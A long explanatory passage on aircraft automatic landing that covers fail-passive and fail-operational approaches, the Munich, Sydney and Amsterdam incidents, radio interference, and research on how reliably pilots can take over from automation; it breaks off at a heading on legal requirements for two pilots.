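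Below 200 ft, height calls are based on the radio altimeter. The FAA recommends automatic calls near the ground, because a pilot reading out heights has less attention for everything else. EASA requires an "approaching minima" call. If this comes 100 ft above the decision height, the pilots have about eight seconds to prepare for the decision.

The pilot who would take over keeps both feet near the rudder pedals and both hands on the controls and thrust levers, but only lightly, because pressing too hard could disconnect the autopilot. This pilot watches the landing to know exactly where the aircraft is and how it is moving, and so can take over without first having to work that out. EASA does not expect the pilot to find faults faster than the system's own monitors can.

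At about 50 ft, the display should change to flare mode and the nose should start to rise. If neither happens, the crew must immediately go around or flare by hand, because the aircraft will hit the runway in about four seconds at its approach descent rate.

After touchdown, one pilot watches the centreline while the other checks that the spoilers have come up and the aircraft is slowing. The centreline lights change from white to alternating red and white 3,000 ft before the end of the runway, and to all red for the last 1,000 ft. If the aircraft drifts off the centreline, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and steers with the rudder pedals.

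### A decision height of 50 ft, or none

On a fail-passive approach with a decision height of 50 ft, the pilot must see at least three consecutive lights by that height. These can be approach, touchdown zone, centreline or edge lights. The pilot uses them to check that the aircraft is in line with the runway and not drifting sideways.

At the lowest permitted RVR, this view is enough for the pilots to check an automatic landing but not to land by eye. The FAA states that an RVR of 600 ft is not sufficient for landing by eye without guidance. If the autopilot disconnects at a height of 40 ft, the crew should therefore normally go around, even though they can see the runway. A pilot can still land if landing seems safer.

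On a fail-operational approach with no decision height, the pilots make their last planned decision at the alert height, based on the state of the equipment rather than on what they can see. The airline chooses this height, which must be at most 200 ft and is usually at least 50 ft. The table is for an alert height of 200 ft and a second aircraft with a fail-operational rollout system.

| | Fail-passive, 50 ft decision height | Fail-operational, no decision height |
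|---|---|---|
| Lowest US touchdown RVR | 600 ft | 300 ft |
| Required view before landing | Three consecutive lights | None |
| Landing system fault at 500 ft | Go around | Go around |
| Landing system fault at 150 ft | Go around | Continue after a single fault |
| Landing system fault at 30 ft | Normally go around | Continue after a single fault |
| Rollout system fault | Pilot may have to steer | System keeps steering after a single fault |

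Some fail-operational approaches have a decision height. On these, the pilot needs to see only one centreline light, but must keep it in view. Even when there is no decision height, the FAA does not require a crew to continue after a fault below the alert height, so they can still go around.

### Why good weather can mean less protection

In good weather the pilots can see the runway, but the radio beams may be less reliable. The airport does not need low-visibility procedures, so aircraft can move through the sensitive area and controllers can use normal spacing. A departing aircraft disturbed the localizer shortly before the 777 left the runway at Munich in 2011. In the United States, controllers do not have to protect even the critical area when the cloud base is at least 800 ft and the visibility at least 2 miles.

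The runway may also have only a Category I ILS, with slower fault detection and a localizer that nobody has assessed for rollout. The FAA allows automatic landings on such runways but expects precautions:

- The airline should keep a list of runways that are or are not suitable.
- The crew must check for warnings such as "localizer unusable inside the threshold".
- The crew should ask controllers to protect the critical area, and watch for deviations whether or not they do.

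An out-of-date database can also cause trouble. Some aircraft use stored data to convert between true and magnetic headings, then compare the result with the published runway course. If the two differ by more than about 3 or 4 degrees, the autopilot may disconnect.

The combination can be especially awkward in moderately poor weather. With an RVR of 600 m and a cloud base of 250 ft, a European airport may not have started low-visibility procedures. Yet the crew would first see the approach lights little more than 20 seconds before touchdown, and the runway even later. Even in clear air, the crew may have little time to correct an error. If a false signal turned an aircraft 3 degrees away from the centreline just after touchdown at 140 knots, its outer wheels could reach the edge of a 150 ft wide runway in about four and a half seconds.

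## What has gone wrong with automatic landings?

In the best-documented cases, the automation worked largely as designed but used false information. At Munich in 2011 and near Sydney in 2025, other aircraft disturbed the airport's radio beams, which are outside the certified system. At Amsterdam in 2009, the false information came from a faulty radio altimeter, which is part of that system. Only the Amsterdam accident was fatal, and that aircraft was not making an automatic landing.

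### Munich, 2011: a disturbed localizer

On 3 November 2011 a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 was returning to Munich from Manchester with 147 passengers and 15 crew. The morning fog had thinned, and visibility was 2,000 m with a cloud base of about 300 ft. The captain chose an automatic landing, which the airline's manual recommended when visibility was 2,000 m or less. The manual also warned that other aircraft could disturb the beams when low-visibility procedures were not in force, and told pilots to guard the controls.

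The airport had ended its Category II and III operations about an hour earlier. German rules let a crew request the protection of those operations in better weather, but this crew did not tell the controllers about the autoland. The tower controller was clearing a backlog of departures and let a regional jet, a BAe 146-RJ85, take off ahead of the 777. Under international guidance for low visibility, a departing aircraft should pass the localizer aerials before the arriving one descends to 200 ft. The regional jet passed them about half a minute too late.

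The times in the BFU report give this sequence, counted from the moment the 777 crossed the runway threshold:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −56 | The regional jet starts its take-off run, with the 777 2.1 nautical miles out |
| −7 | The localizer signal becomes irregular, with the 777 at about 110 ft |
| +1 | The signal starts to show a growing error to the right |
| +7 | The 777's left main wheels touch the runway |
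| +9 | The captain starts to press the right rudder pedal |
| +14 | The 777 leaves the left side of the runway at 123 knots |
| +17 | The autopilot disconnects |
| +20 | The regional jet flies over the localizer aerials |
| +42 | The 777 stops on the grass to the right of the runway |

The false signal indicated that the 777 was right of the centreline, so the autopilot turned left. Because all three onboard receivers picked up the same signal, comparing them could not reveal the error. The disturbance was too short for the ground monitors to detect.

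The pilots noticed a problem only at about 30 ft, when the aircraft banked to the left. The captain called for the go-around flap setting and apparently pressed the go-around button, but the left wheels touched down at the same moment. The 777's computers disable the automatic go-around once the landing gear is less than 2 ft above the ground and one main leg carries weight. The automatic go-around therefore did not engage, and the pilots did not understand why.

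Both pilots then pushed the right rudder pedal. This had no effect while the autopilot was engaged, and by the time the force on the pedals disconnected it, the aircraft was already on the grass. The rudder then swung fully to the right and the 777 turned back across the runway. Nobody was hurt, and the only damage was to crops. The disconnect switch on the control column would have given the pilots control of the rudder immediately, but they had only seven seconds between touching down and reaching the runway edge, and the captain had prepared for an automatic go-around.

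The BFU named the decision to use autoland without the necessary conditions on the ground as one immediate cause, and the manual's recommendation as the systemic cause. The position of the aerials probably also reduced the margin. In 2010 the airport had moved them from 350 m to 1,000 m beyond the runway to reduce reflections from the Airbus A380. A departing aircraft at 140 knots takes nine seconds to cover the extra 650 m.

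Afterwards the airline trained its pilots in the simulator for localizer errors below 50 ft and for go-arounds after touchdown. The BFU also argued that all crews should tell controllers in good time if they plan an autoland when low-visibility procedures are not in force. The German air traffic service said the controller would have held the regional jet if he had known about the autoland. The BFU published its report 85 months after the incident, according to Aerossurance's *B777 in Autoland Mode Left Runway* (2018).

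### Sydney, 2025: the crew told the controllers

On 10 September 2025, a Tasman Cargo Airlines Boeing 767 was carrying freight from Hong Kong to Sydney, where the crew planned a practice autoland as a routine check of the aircraft's systems. They told the controllers, but the beam still had no protection. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *Descent below glideslope involving Boeing 767, VH-XQU near Sydney Airport* (2026) describes how the crew announced the autoland from cruising height and confirmed it with the approach controller, who passed the message to the tower.

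The first officer and a relief pilot assumed that this would keep other aircraft out of the critical area. The captain assumed the same because of the rain and low cloud. All three were wrong, and the airline's training had not explained when controllers protect the area. As the 767 met the glide slope, two A380s were taxiing past the glide slope aerial.

At Sydney, the 767's autopilot captured the disturbed signal and lowered the nose by about 2 degrees. Like the 777, the 767 has a monitor that should make the autopilot ignore disturbed beams. The monitor had not stopped the 777 at Munich from following a false signal. It worked on the 767, but the autopilot then held an attitude that was already too steep. The first warnings appeared 15 seconds after the nose went down, and the aircraft kept descending at an average of 1,650 ft per minute.

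The pilots saw the warnings but spent the next minute discussing how to continue using the localizer alone, because they were still high and thought they had time. The relief pilot told them they were below the glide slope and asked them to slow the descent. At 1,850 ft, about 1,000 ft below the correct path, the first officer disconnected the autopilot and levelled off. The aircraft sank another 150 ft before the crew began a go-around, just as a controller warned them that they were low. They landed safely on the second attempt.

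The crew's takeover prevented harm, but it came late. At its rate of descent, the 767 would have reached sea level in another 67 seconds, several miles short of the runway. Under the aircraft's manual, pilots were to disconnect the autopilot if they noticed unwanted behaviour, and the crew had an indication of such behaviour more than a minute before they acted. The captain later asked air traffic control whether anything could have disturbed the signal and was told no.

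The airline now requires a go-around after this kind of failure. It has also improved its training on critical areas, and the pilot who will fly the autoland must take control before the approach begins. Boeing had separately started to update the 767's software, for release in 2027. The new version will:

- limit the descent to 3.25 degrees while the autopilot is ignoring the beams
- display "NO AUTOLAND" after 15 seconds in that mode, if the aircraft is still above alert height
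- disconnect the autopilot ten seconds later, if the aircraft is still above 500 ft.

At a ground speed of 170 knots, the 767's descent rate would have meant a path of about 5.5 degrees, so the first change alone would have made a large difference. But the update does not stop the interference. Sydney also shows a gap in the BFU's proposal, because telling a controller about an autoland helps only if the controller then protects the beams or says they are unprotected.

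### Amsterdam, 2009: a false height inside the aircraft

Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, crashed about 1.5 km short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on 25 February 2009. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The crew were flying a Category I approach with one autopilot engaged, and a pilot would have had to land by hand, so the accident was not a failure of automatic landing, though people often cite it as one. The problem was with the autothrottle, which reduced thrust to idle too early, a step meant for the last 27 ft of a landing.

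The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the fault to the left radio altimeter, which gave a height of −8 ft during the approach and marked the reading as valid. The autothrottle used the left altimeter and would switch to the right one only if the left one reported a fault. The right autopilot was flying the aircraft with the correct height from the right altimeter.

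The false height had already set off several landing gear warnings during the descent. It also stopped the crew from engaging the left autopilot, and this type needs both autopilots for an automatic landing. The captain mentioned the radio altimeter, but the pilots' manuals did not explain that the autothrottle depended on the left radio altimeter even when the right autopilot was flying.

A controller then turned the aircraft towards the runway so late that it met the localizer about 170 ft above the glide slope, and the crew had to descend steeply to reach the glide slope. When they selected the descent, the autothrottle went into its flare mode, displayed "RETARD" and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The steep descent hid the fault because pilots would expect idle thrust while losing height and speed.

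The aircraft reached the glide slope at about 1,300 ft and 169 knots, but the engines stayed at idle. The autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the path, and the speed fell by about one knot per second, dropping below the selected 144 knots at 750 ft. The pilots were still working through the landing checklist, although the airline's rules required a go-around if it was not finished by 1,000 ft. The captain was also instructing the first officer, who was new to the airline, and the third pilot, who was there as an extra safeguard, was passing a message to the cabin crew.

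At 460 ft and 107 knots, the control columns shook to warn of a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. The first officer pushed the thrust levers about halfway forward. The captain took control, and the autothrottle, still in flare mode, pulled the levers back to idle. One of the pilots soon switched the autothrottle off, but nobody applied full thrust until nine seconds after the warning. By then the aircraft had stalled at 400 to 450 ft, and recovering from a stall takes 500 to 800 ft of height. Simulator tests showed that full thrust immediately after the warning would have saved the flight.

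### Why a known fault stayed in service

Turkish Airlines had been complaining to Boeing about these altimeters since 2001. It had tried new antennas and seals against moisture, but investigators could not find the cause of the false readings even after the accident. The aircraft's recorded data showed 148 wrong height readings in 1,143 flights over ten months. The autothrottle had gone into flare mode too early on two recent flights, and neither crew had reported it because they could not reproduce the fault on the ground.

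Boeing had reviewed two similar events in 2004, at 2,100 ft and 1,200 ft. It decided that they were not a safety problem because it thought that the fault was very unlikely below 500 ft and that pilots had enough warnings to step in. Boeing was therefore relying partly on pilots to guard against a fault that it had not told them about.

Certification had also missed part of the problem. The Dutch Safety Board found that the calculated failure rate for the altimeter system ignored how its computer, antennas and cables could affect one another. The Board also questioned dividing failures by total flight hours, because a false height can cut the thrust in this way only during the approach. If the dangerous period lasts five minutes of a three-hour flight, averaging over the whole flight makes the risk in that period look 36 times smaller than it is.

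Since 2006, new 737s had come with software that allowed the flare mode only if the two altimeters agreed to within 20 ft, though in tests it did not always prevent the fault. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, could not use the software because their autothrottle came from another manufacturer. After the accident, Boeing warned airlines about the false readings and looked into a similar comparison for the older aircraft. Turkish Airlines added stall recovery to its regular simulator training.

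### 5G signals and the radio altimeter

A strong radio signal from the ground could disturb every altimeter on an aircraft at once, so comparing their readings might not reveal the error.

Radio altimeters operate at 4.2 to 4.4 GHz and need sensitive receivers to pick up a faint echo. A powerful transmitter on a nearby frequency can overwhelm a receiver with a poor filter, and it may also leak energy into the altimeter's own band. At best, the altimeter reports a fault and the crew go around. It is much more dangerous if the altimeter marks a wrong height as valid, as happened at Amsterdam.

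When American companies began 5G phone service between 3.7 and 3.98 GHz in January 2022, the FAA restricted low-visibility landings at affected airports for aircraft whose altimeters it had not cleared. Airlines then fitted filters or newer altimeters. No well-known landing accident has resulted from 5G, but because of the restrictions and refits, that is weak evidence that unprotected altimeters would have been safe.

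The frequency gap between wireless services and aircraft altimeters will now shrink. In July 2026 the US communications regulator opened another 160 MHz of the band between 3.98 and 4.2 GHz to wireless companies. If they receive the part next to the existing wireless service, the gap will fall from 220 MHz to 60 MHz.

The FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026), a final rule signed the same month, will require all radio altimeters on aircraft operating in the United States to meet a new performance standard, according to an FAA statement. AIN's *FAA Issues Radio Altimeter Upgrade Mandate* (2026) gives the deadlines as 30 December 2030 for US airlines and large foreign airliners, and 31 October 2034 for everyone else. Until then, the safety of aircraft with older altimeters depends on where, when and how powerfully the new transmitters operate.

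### Jamming and false satellite signals

GLS has no beams that taxiing aircraft could bend, but the satellite signals it uses reach the ground with only about a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt. A small transmitter nearby can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing).

Newark airport in New Jersey had trouble with jamming soon after it installed a GBAS ground station in 2009. Drivers on the motorway beside the airport were carrying cheap jammers, usually to stop their employers from tracking them, and these interrupted the station's reception. In 2013 the communications regulator proposed a fine of almost $32,000 for one driver.

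Jamming mainly removes guidance. The equipment detects the loss and warns the crew, who can go around and use an ILS if the airport has one. Jamming can still stop flights altogether. In spring 2024 Finnair suspended its service to Tartu in Estonia for a month because interference had forced two flights to turn back and the airport then had no suitable approach without satellite navigation. A GLS runway without an ILS would have the same weakness, although the Tartu approaches were not GLS.

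Spoofing is harder to defend against, because the equipment may accept the false position. The safety case for GLS relies heavily on the ground station to detect satellite errors, which works when the station and the aircraft receive the same faulty signal. The station cannot detect a spoofer whose signal reaches only the aircraft. Even a height error of 10 m would move the touchdown point by hundreds of feet. The aircraft can compare the satellite position with its inertial sensors, which no radio signal can disturb, but a false position that drifts slowly is hard to tell from ordinary sensor error.

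The widespread use of ILS limits the danger for now, but the risk will grow if airports remove ILS equipment because they have GLS.

### What accident statistics can show

No well-known fatal airline accident happened during an automatic landing. This is encouraging, but there have probably been too few automatic landings to confirm the old British safety target, which would take 30 million without an accident. Airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year. If 1% end in an automatic landing, that is 400,000 a year, and reaching 30 million would take 75 years. At 0.5%, it would take 150 years.

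Less serious accidents are more common, but still too rare for a reliable comparison with manual landings. Suppose that aircraft run off the runway once in a million manual landings. If autoland were no better, it would average about four such accidents in ten years, with a 9% chance of one or none. A decade with a single case like Munich would therefore not prove that autoland was safer.

The comparison would also be biased in both directions. More manual landings than autolands take place on windy days, when landing is hardest, but most landings in thick fog are autolands, and fog gives a pilot less chance to correct a mistake.

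Accident categories also make the record harder to interpret. The Sydney event did not end in an automatic landing because the crew abandoned the attempt. At Auckland in January 2023, an Air New Zealand Boeing 777 veered off the runway under manual control. New Zealand's accident investigator, TAIC (2025), concluded that heavy rain had probably contributed to a late change from autopilot to manual flying. A count of autoland accidents would exclude the Auckland event, even though the handover from the automation was part of the problem.

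Reports of minor faults are even less complete. Boeing estimated that altimeters on 737s of this generation gave a false height without a warning 456 times in 2008, or about once every 17,500 flight hours. Recorded data from the aircraft that crashed at Amsterdam showed about one such error every 23 hours. That aircraft may have been unusually bad, but a 750-fold difference suggests that pilots were missing or not reporting most of the errors.

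Researchers could answer some of these questions much sooner from flight data than from accidents. Modern recorders store whether the autopilot was engaged at touchdown and when the pilots disconnected it, so airlines could count automatic landings and takeovers without relying on pilots to report them. If crews took over in one in 1,000 autolands, there would be about 400 takeovers a year worldwide, enough to measure the rate to within about 10%. To make the figure useful, airlines would also have to record the weather, whether the airport was protecting the beams, and why the pilots took over.

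## How reliable are pilots as a backup for automation?

Pilots handle most malfunctions well, and they usually have minutes to think about them. They do worse when a fault surprises them or they have to work out which instrument is wrong. A failed autoland may leave them only a few seconds to respond, and the experiments on pilots are too small to show that people are as dependable as the safety calculations assume.

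### Bainbridge's ironies

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants but includes some examples from the flight deck. A designer who considers people unreliable automates as much of their work as possible and leaves the operator whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator is left to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

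Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. A practised operator makes a few well-timed corrections, but one who has spent months watching a machine may correct too much or too late. The system then swings back and forth, and the operator cannot tell whether the original fault or their own handling is the cause. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the automation disengages, so the operator then needs more skill than usual.

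The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once can use only the little they already know.

Monitoring is also hard. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to detect the event, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails.

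The half-hour limit matters less for autoland, because the descent from 1,500 ft takes about two minutes and the crew know in advance when it will happen. Lack of practice matters more, because pilots never land by hand in the thickest fog. Bainbridge also warned that automation can hide a fault by correcting for its effects until it can no longer do so, much as the autopilot at Amsterdam kept raising the nose while the speed fell.

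She argued that if a failure gives people only a few seconds to respond and no earlier warning, the system needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If such a response is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system. Her example was a nuclear reactor, which she contrasted with an aircraft, but the last 100 ft of a landing in fog fit her description better than most of a flight does. Fail-operational autoland provides this kind of automatic response. For slightly slower failures, she thought operators could gain time with a thoroughly drilled action, as pilots do by going around after a fail-passive system disconnects.

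### Which skills fade

Thirty years later, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how much of their manual flying skill airline pilots had lost. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging almost 18,000 flying hours, each spent about five hours on the experiment, mostly in a NASA simulator. They flew with different parts of the automation switched off. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but would not point out problems or suggest solutions.

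The sixteen pilots still flew well by hand. In 32 approaches without the autopilot, they made only three full-scale deviations from the localizer or glide slope, and they noticed each one quickly and went around. Only two of the pilots said they ever practised with all the automation off.

The go-around was harder than the approach. The pilots missed their assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 14 of 64 cases during the go-around, compared with 3 of 96 during the approach. This is worrying because fail-passive landings rely on the go-around.

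The pilots' thinking skills had declined more than their handling skills. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, only one completed the arrival, approach and go-around without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum height for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after going around. Most could still operate the old navigation equipment, but their errors came from losing track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally shows them.

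The researchers then switched off the system that warns of faulty instruments and introduced three faults.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed more than 300 ft from their assigned height |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
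| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

Almost everyone noticed each fault, but many kept following the faulty instrument. With the false airspeed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. The test was harder than normal flying in that the warning system was off and no other pilot spoke up, but easier in that pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

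Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew with neither the autopilot nor its guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. With only sixteen pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The correlation also does not prove that daydreaming erodes skill, since weaker pilots might daydream more.

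Accident reports provide similar evidence. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) reviewed 26 accidents that involved control of the flight path. Manual handling errors contributed to more than 60% of them, and in more than half the pilots were "out of the control loop" and not ready to take over. The working group, which included the FAA, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, chose accidents relevant to its subject, so these percentages do not describe accidents in general. They also do not prove that automation caused the errors. Almost every group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual skills, but few could offer direct evidence, because airlines seldom measure those skills.

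### Watching the wrong display

Pilots can also miss changes in what the automation is doing. Researchers tracked the eyes of twenty experienced 747-400 pilots during an hour-long simulator flight with several awkward automation problems. The pilots watched basic readings such as speed and height far more than the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when a mode changed by itself. Sometimes they looked at the display without working out what it meant for the aircraft, so evidence that a pilot looked at the display doesn't always mean they understood it.

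This task is easier during an automatic landing than during most of the flight, because the pilots know which modes should appear and at what height. Knowing this in advance probably helps them avoid confusion. The PARC/CAST working group used trained observers' records of how crews used automation on airline flights, and found that checking and calling out modes did not completely prevent confusion. The crews who avoided it had usually thought ahead about what each mode would do.

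Two pilots should notice more than one pilot would, but there is little research on how they share the monitoring. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews, partly because earlier studies had concentrated on the pilot flying. A second pilot adds little to the monitoring if both pilots look at the same instrument and neither looks at the mode display.

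### What surprise does

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, put twenty airline pilots through the same simulated stall twice, once when they expected it and once when they didn't. The pilots first practised recovering from eight dangerous situations, four of them stalls, and repeated the last one until they got it right. In the test, a tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator trimmed the aircraft nose-up without the pilots' knowledge.

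The researchers told the pilots that the expected stall would happen as they crossed a landmark. The surprise stall began while the pilots were reading a sickness scale beside the thrust levers, believing that they were about to judge an illusion of movement. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first. The pilots had significantly more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them, although they had just practised it.

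The researchers distinguish surprise from startle, the body's reaction to something sudden or threatening. A surprised pilot has to give up one explanation of what is happening and find another before choosing what to do. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which pilots also took longer to respond to unexpected events.

A pilot supervising an autoland should be closer to the expected case, because the crew have briefed for a failure and one pilot is ready to take over. But that pilot may have watched many automatic landings without a failure, and so may not expect one despite the briefing. The experiment cannot show how much the briefing helps.

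### The seconds left below 100 feet

Suppose a fail-passive autopilot disconnects with a warning, and the aircraft keeps sinking at the same rate until the pilot pulls up at 0.2 g. The table shows how long the pilot can wait before pulling up and still keep the wheels off the runway. For heights of 50 ft and below, the table uses the sink rates from the flare formula in the first section.

| Height at disconnection | Sink rate (ft per second) | Longest delay before pulling up |
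|---|---|---|
| 100 ft | 12.4 | 7.1 seconds |
| 80 ft | 12.4 | 5.5 seconds |
| 50 ft | 12 | 3.2 seconds |
| 30 ft | 8 | 3.1 seconds |
| 20 ft | 6 | 2.9 seconds |
| 10 ft | 4 | 2.2 seconds |

The time available drops quickly to about three seconds at 50 ft, then changes little until 20 ft because the flare has already slowed the descent. The situations in the lower rows are harder than they look, because the thrust levers may already be at idle and jet engines take several seconds to reach full power. However, touching the runway during a go-around is not in itself an accident, and even a late pull-up softens the landing.

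The delay includes hearing the warning, understanding it, choosing an action and moving the controls. A pilot who expects this failure and has practiced a single response could plausibly do all that in a second or two, but one who first tries to find out what went wrong could easily use up the whole margin. If there is no warning, the delay also includes the time the pilot takes to notice the problem.

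Quick reactions are not enough if the pilot chooses the wrong control, as the captain at Munich did by pressing the rudder pedal instead of the disconnect switch. The Sydney crew spent a minute discussing their warnings, which would have been far too long below 100 ft.

Landman and colleagues timed their pilots' responses, but they caution that the distraction probably affected those times. Recovering from a stall is also a different task from going around in fog. The experiment shows that surprise makes a trained response less reliable, but its times are not a sound estimate of how long pilots need to take over from autoland.

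These experiments are also too small to establish reliability. Even if all sixteen of Casner's pilots had handled a fault perfectly, the true failure rate could have been as high as 17% (at 95% confidence). That is far above the 1% that the certification limits imply for some failures.

### When crews put things right

Besides studies of failures, the PARC/CAST working group used reports from trained observers who watched crews at work on 9,155 airline flights around the world. Aircraft malfunctions posed a threat on 20% of normal flights, and bad weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten followed exactly the plan the crew had first entered into the flight computer.

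The group defines a threat as anything that can complicate a flight and may reduce its safety margins, so many of these malfunctions were probably minor. The NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) describes the same 20% as malfunctions that required the crew to intervene, which is a stronger claim than the original figure supports.

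Even so, the observations are encouraging. About 1,830 of the 9,155 flights, or 20 per cent, had malfunctions. If all of them ended safely, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one malfunction in 610 leads to an accident. Both the pilots and the aircraft's design deserve credit, because duplicate systems make many faults harmless.

In *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) studied 14 accidents for the FAA in which the crew had prevented the worst outcome. The best known is United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10 that lost all three hydraulic systems in 1989 when its tail engine broke apart. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered such a failure so unlikely that there was no procedure for it. The crew, helped by an instructor who was on board as a passenger, found that they could steer a little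 by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, and 185 of the 296 people on board survived.

British Airways flight 38 is a closer comparison with autoland, because both engines of the Boeing 777 lost power at low height on the approach to Heathrow in 2008. British investigators judged that the crew faced an unprecedented situation and kept the aircraft under control, with its wings level, until it hit the ground.

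Sarter and colleagues selected these accidents because the crews did well, so the cases do not show how often crews succeed. The researchers also compared five accidents in which both engines failed. The outcomes differed greatly, partly because of what the crews did. Pilots can solve problems that no designer foresaw, but they do not always do so.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge, argues more broadly that engineers use training, procedures, design and automation to reduce variation in what people do, yet few of these measures would work if people did not adapt them to the situation. This is persuasive for most of a flight, when weather and traffic keep changing the plan, but less so at 60 ft in fog, where a pilot has no time to invent a solution and the safest response is probably one the crew have rehearsed many times.

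### Why nobody knows how many accidents pilots prevent

Accident reports undercount pilots' successful interventions because investigators write them only after accidents. Suppose that crews meet 1,000 dangerous faults, deal correctly with 990 and mishandle the other ten, which all end in crashes. Investigators would find human error in every crash, although the pilots succeeded 99% of the time. The commonly cited share of accidents involving human error, 70 to 80%, is therefore a poor measure of how often pilots fail.

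Incident reports supply only some of the missing data. Holbrook and colleagues found that reporting systems have detailed categories for errors but few for good decisions. Pilots and controllers also told them that people seldom report routine adjustments because they see these as part of the job. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), written by a NASA team and published by ALPA, the main US pilots' union, says that pilots spend most of their time creating good outcomes and limiting bad ones. That may be true, but it does not show how many flights would have crashed without their actions.

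*Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019) uses a thought experiment to compare how often human error contributes to accidents with how often crews manage malfunctions. Airlines made about 244 million jet departures from 2007 to 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error contributed to 80% of those accidents, it played a part in about 310. If crews managed malfunctions on 20% of flights, they did so on about 48.8 million flights.

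The comparison is useful, but 48.8 million is not the number of accidents prevented, because not every malfunction would have caused an accident if the crew had done nothing. If one in 10,000 would have, pilots prevented about 4,900 accidents in the decade. If one in a million would have, they prevented about 49. Pilots prevented as many accidents as human error contributed to if the rate was about one in 157,000, but nobody has measured it well enough to know whether it was higher or lower.

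The calculation also depends on what would replace the pilots. Today's aircraft leave some tasks to the crew because the designers knew a crew would be there. An aircraft built to fly without a crew would handle some of the same malfunctions automatically, but would probably introduce new faults.

Flight recordings offer a better way to find interventions. Holbrook's team analysed 1,000 flights, half of which were too fast at 1,000 ft. They trained a program to identify the conditions that tended to precede the excessive speed, then looked for flights that had shown the same warning signs but were not too fast at 1,000 ft. In one, the pilot had slowed the descent in time. With enough recordings, researchers could use this method to estimate how often crews correct a developing problem, although excessive speed at 1,000 ft is much less serious than an accident.

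### Do the remedies work?

In 2013 the PARC/CAST working group recommended that airlines give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, and train and test them on it. It also wanted company policies to support this practice, because some airlines had been telling pilots to use the automation as much as possible. A committee that advises the FAA on airline training followed with *Recommendation 16-10*, on airline policies for managing the flight path. The FAA's own guidance on flightpath management, published in 2022, treats manual flying, the use of automation and monitoring as parts of the same job.

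Practising manual flying is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than one might expect. Casner and colleagues found no significant link between how recently pilots had practised and how well they flew the arrival or approach, but they tested only sixteen pilots and could easily have missed a moderate effect. They still recommended practising without the flight director, which shows pilots where to steer, because following its commands probably does little to maintain instrument-reading skills. Hand-flying in clear weather prepares pilots for only part of the task of landing in fog, and they have to practise taking over from the automation in a simulator.

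Accident rates will not soon show how reliable pilots are as a backup. Airline accidents are so rare that, according to an estimate cited by Holbrook and colleagues, the effect of one safety measure could take up to six years to appear in the figures. By then, too much else would have changed for anyone to be sure what caused the improvement.

Monitoring may be harder to improve than handling. Casner and colleagues doubted whether training could make people much better at watching a system that rarely fails. NASA has tried teaching pilots to monitor by asking themselves questions about what the aircraft is doing and looking for the answers. *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study* (Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator study that tested pilots before and after this training. A test soon after a course measures what pilots have learned,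 but airlines also need to know whether pilots still monitor this way months later on uneventful flights.

Making simulator training less predictable is perhaps the most promising idea. In Casner's study, the pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings handled the three faults no better than the others, possibly because their airlines had trained them on the same few familiar failures. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance*, likewise concluded from the stall experiment that predictable training may not prevent serious mistakes when pilots are surprised.

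Landman then compared predictable training with more varied training and told PsyPost (2018) that the results were very promising. In her doctoral thesis, *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit* (2019), she still described the data as insufficient on how best to train pilots for surprise. Varying the training costs little, since airlines already send pilots to simulators regularly. An instructor could fail the autopilot at 150 ft in one session, at 40 ft in the next and not at all in the third, so the pilots could not prepare for a particular moment.

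## Why do airliners still need two pilots?

The two-pilot rule covers the whole flight. The second pilot shares the work, catches mistakes and takes over if the other pilot falls ill. Autoland does some of that work for only about two minutes, less than 2% of a two-hour flight, and a fit crew has to set it up.

### What the law requires

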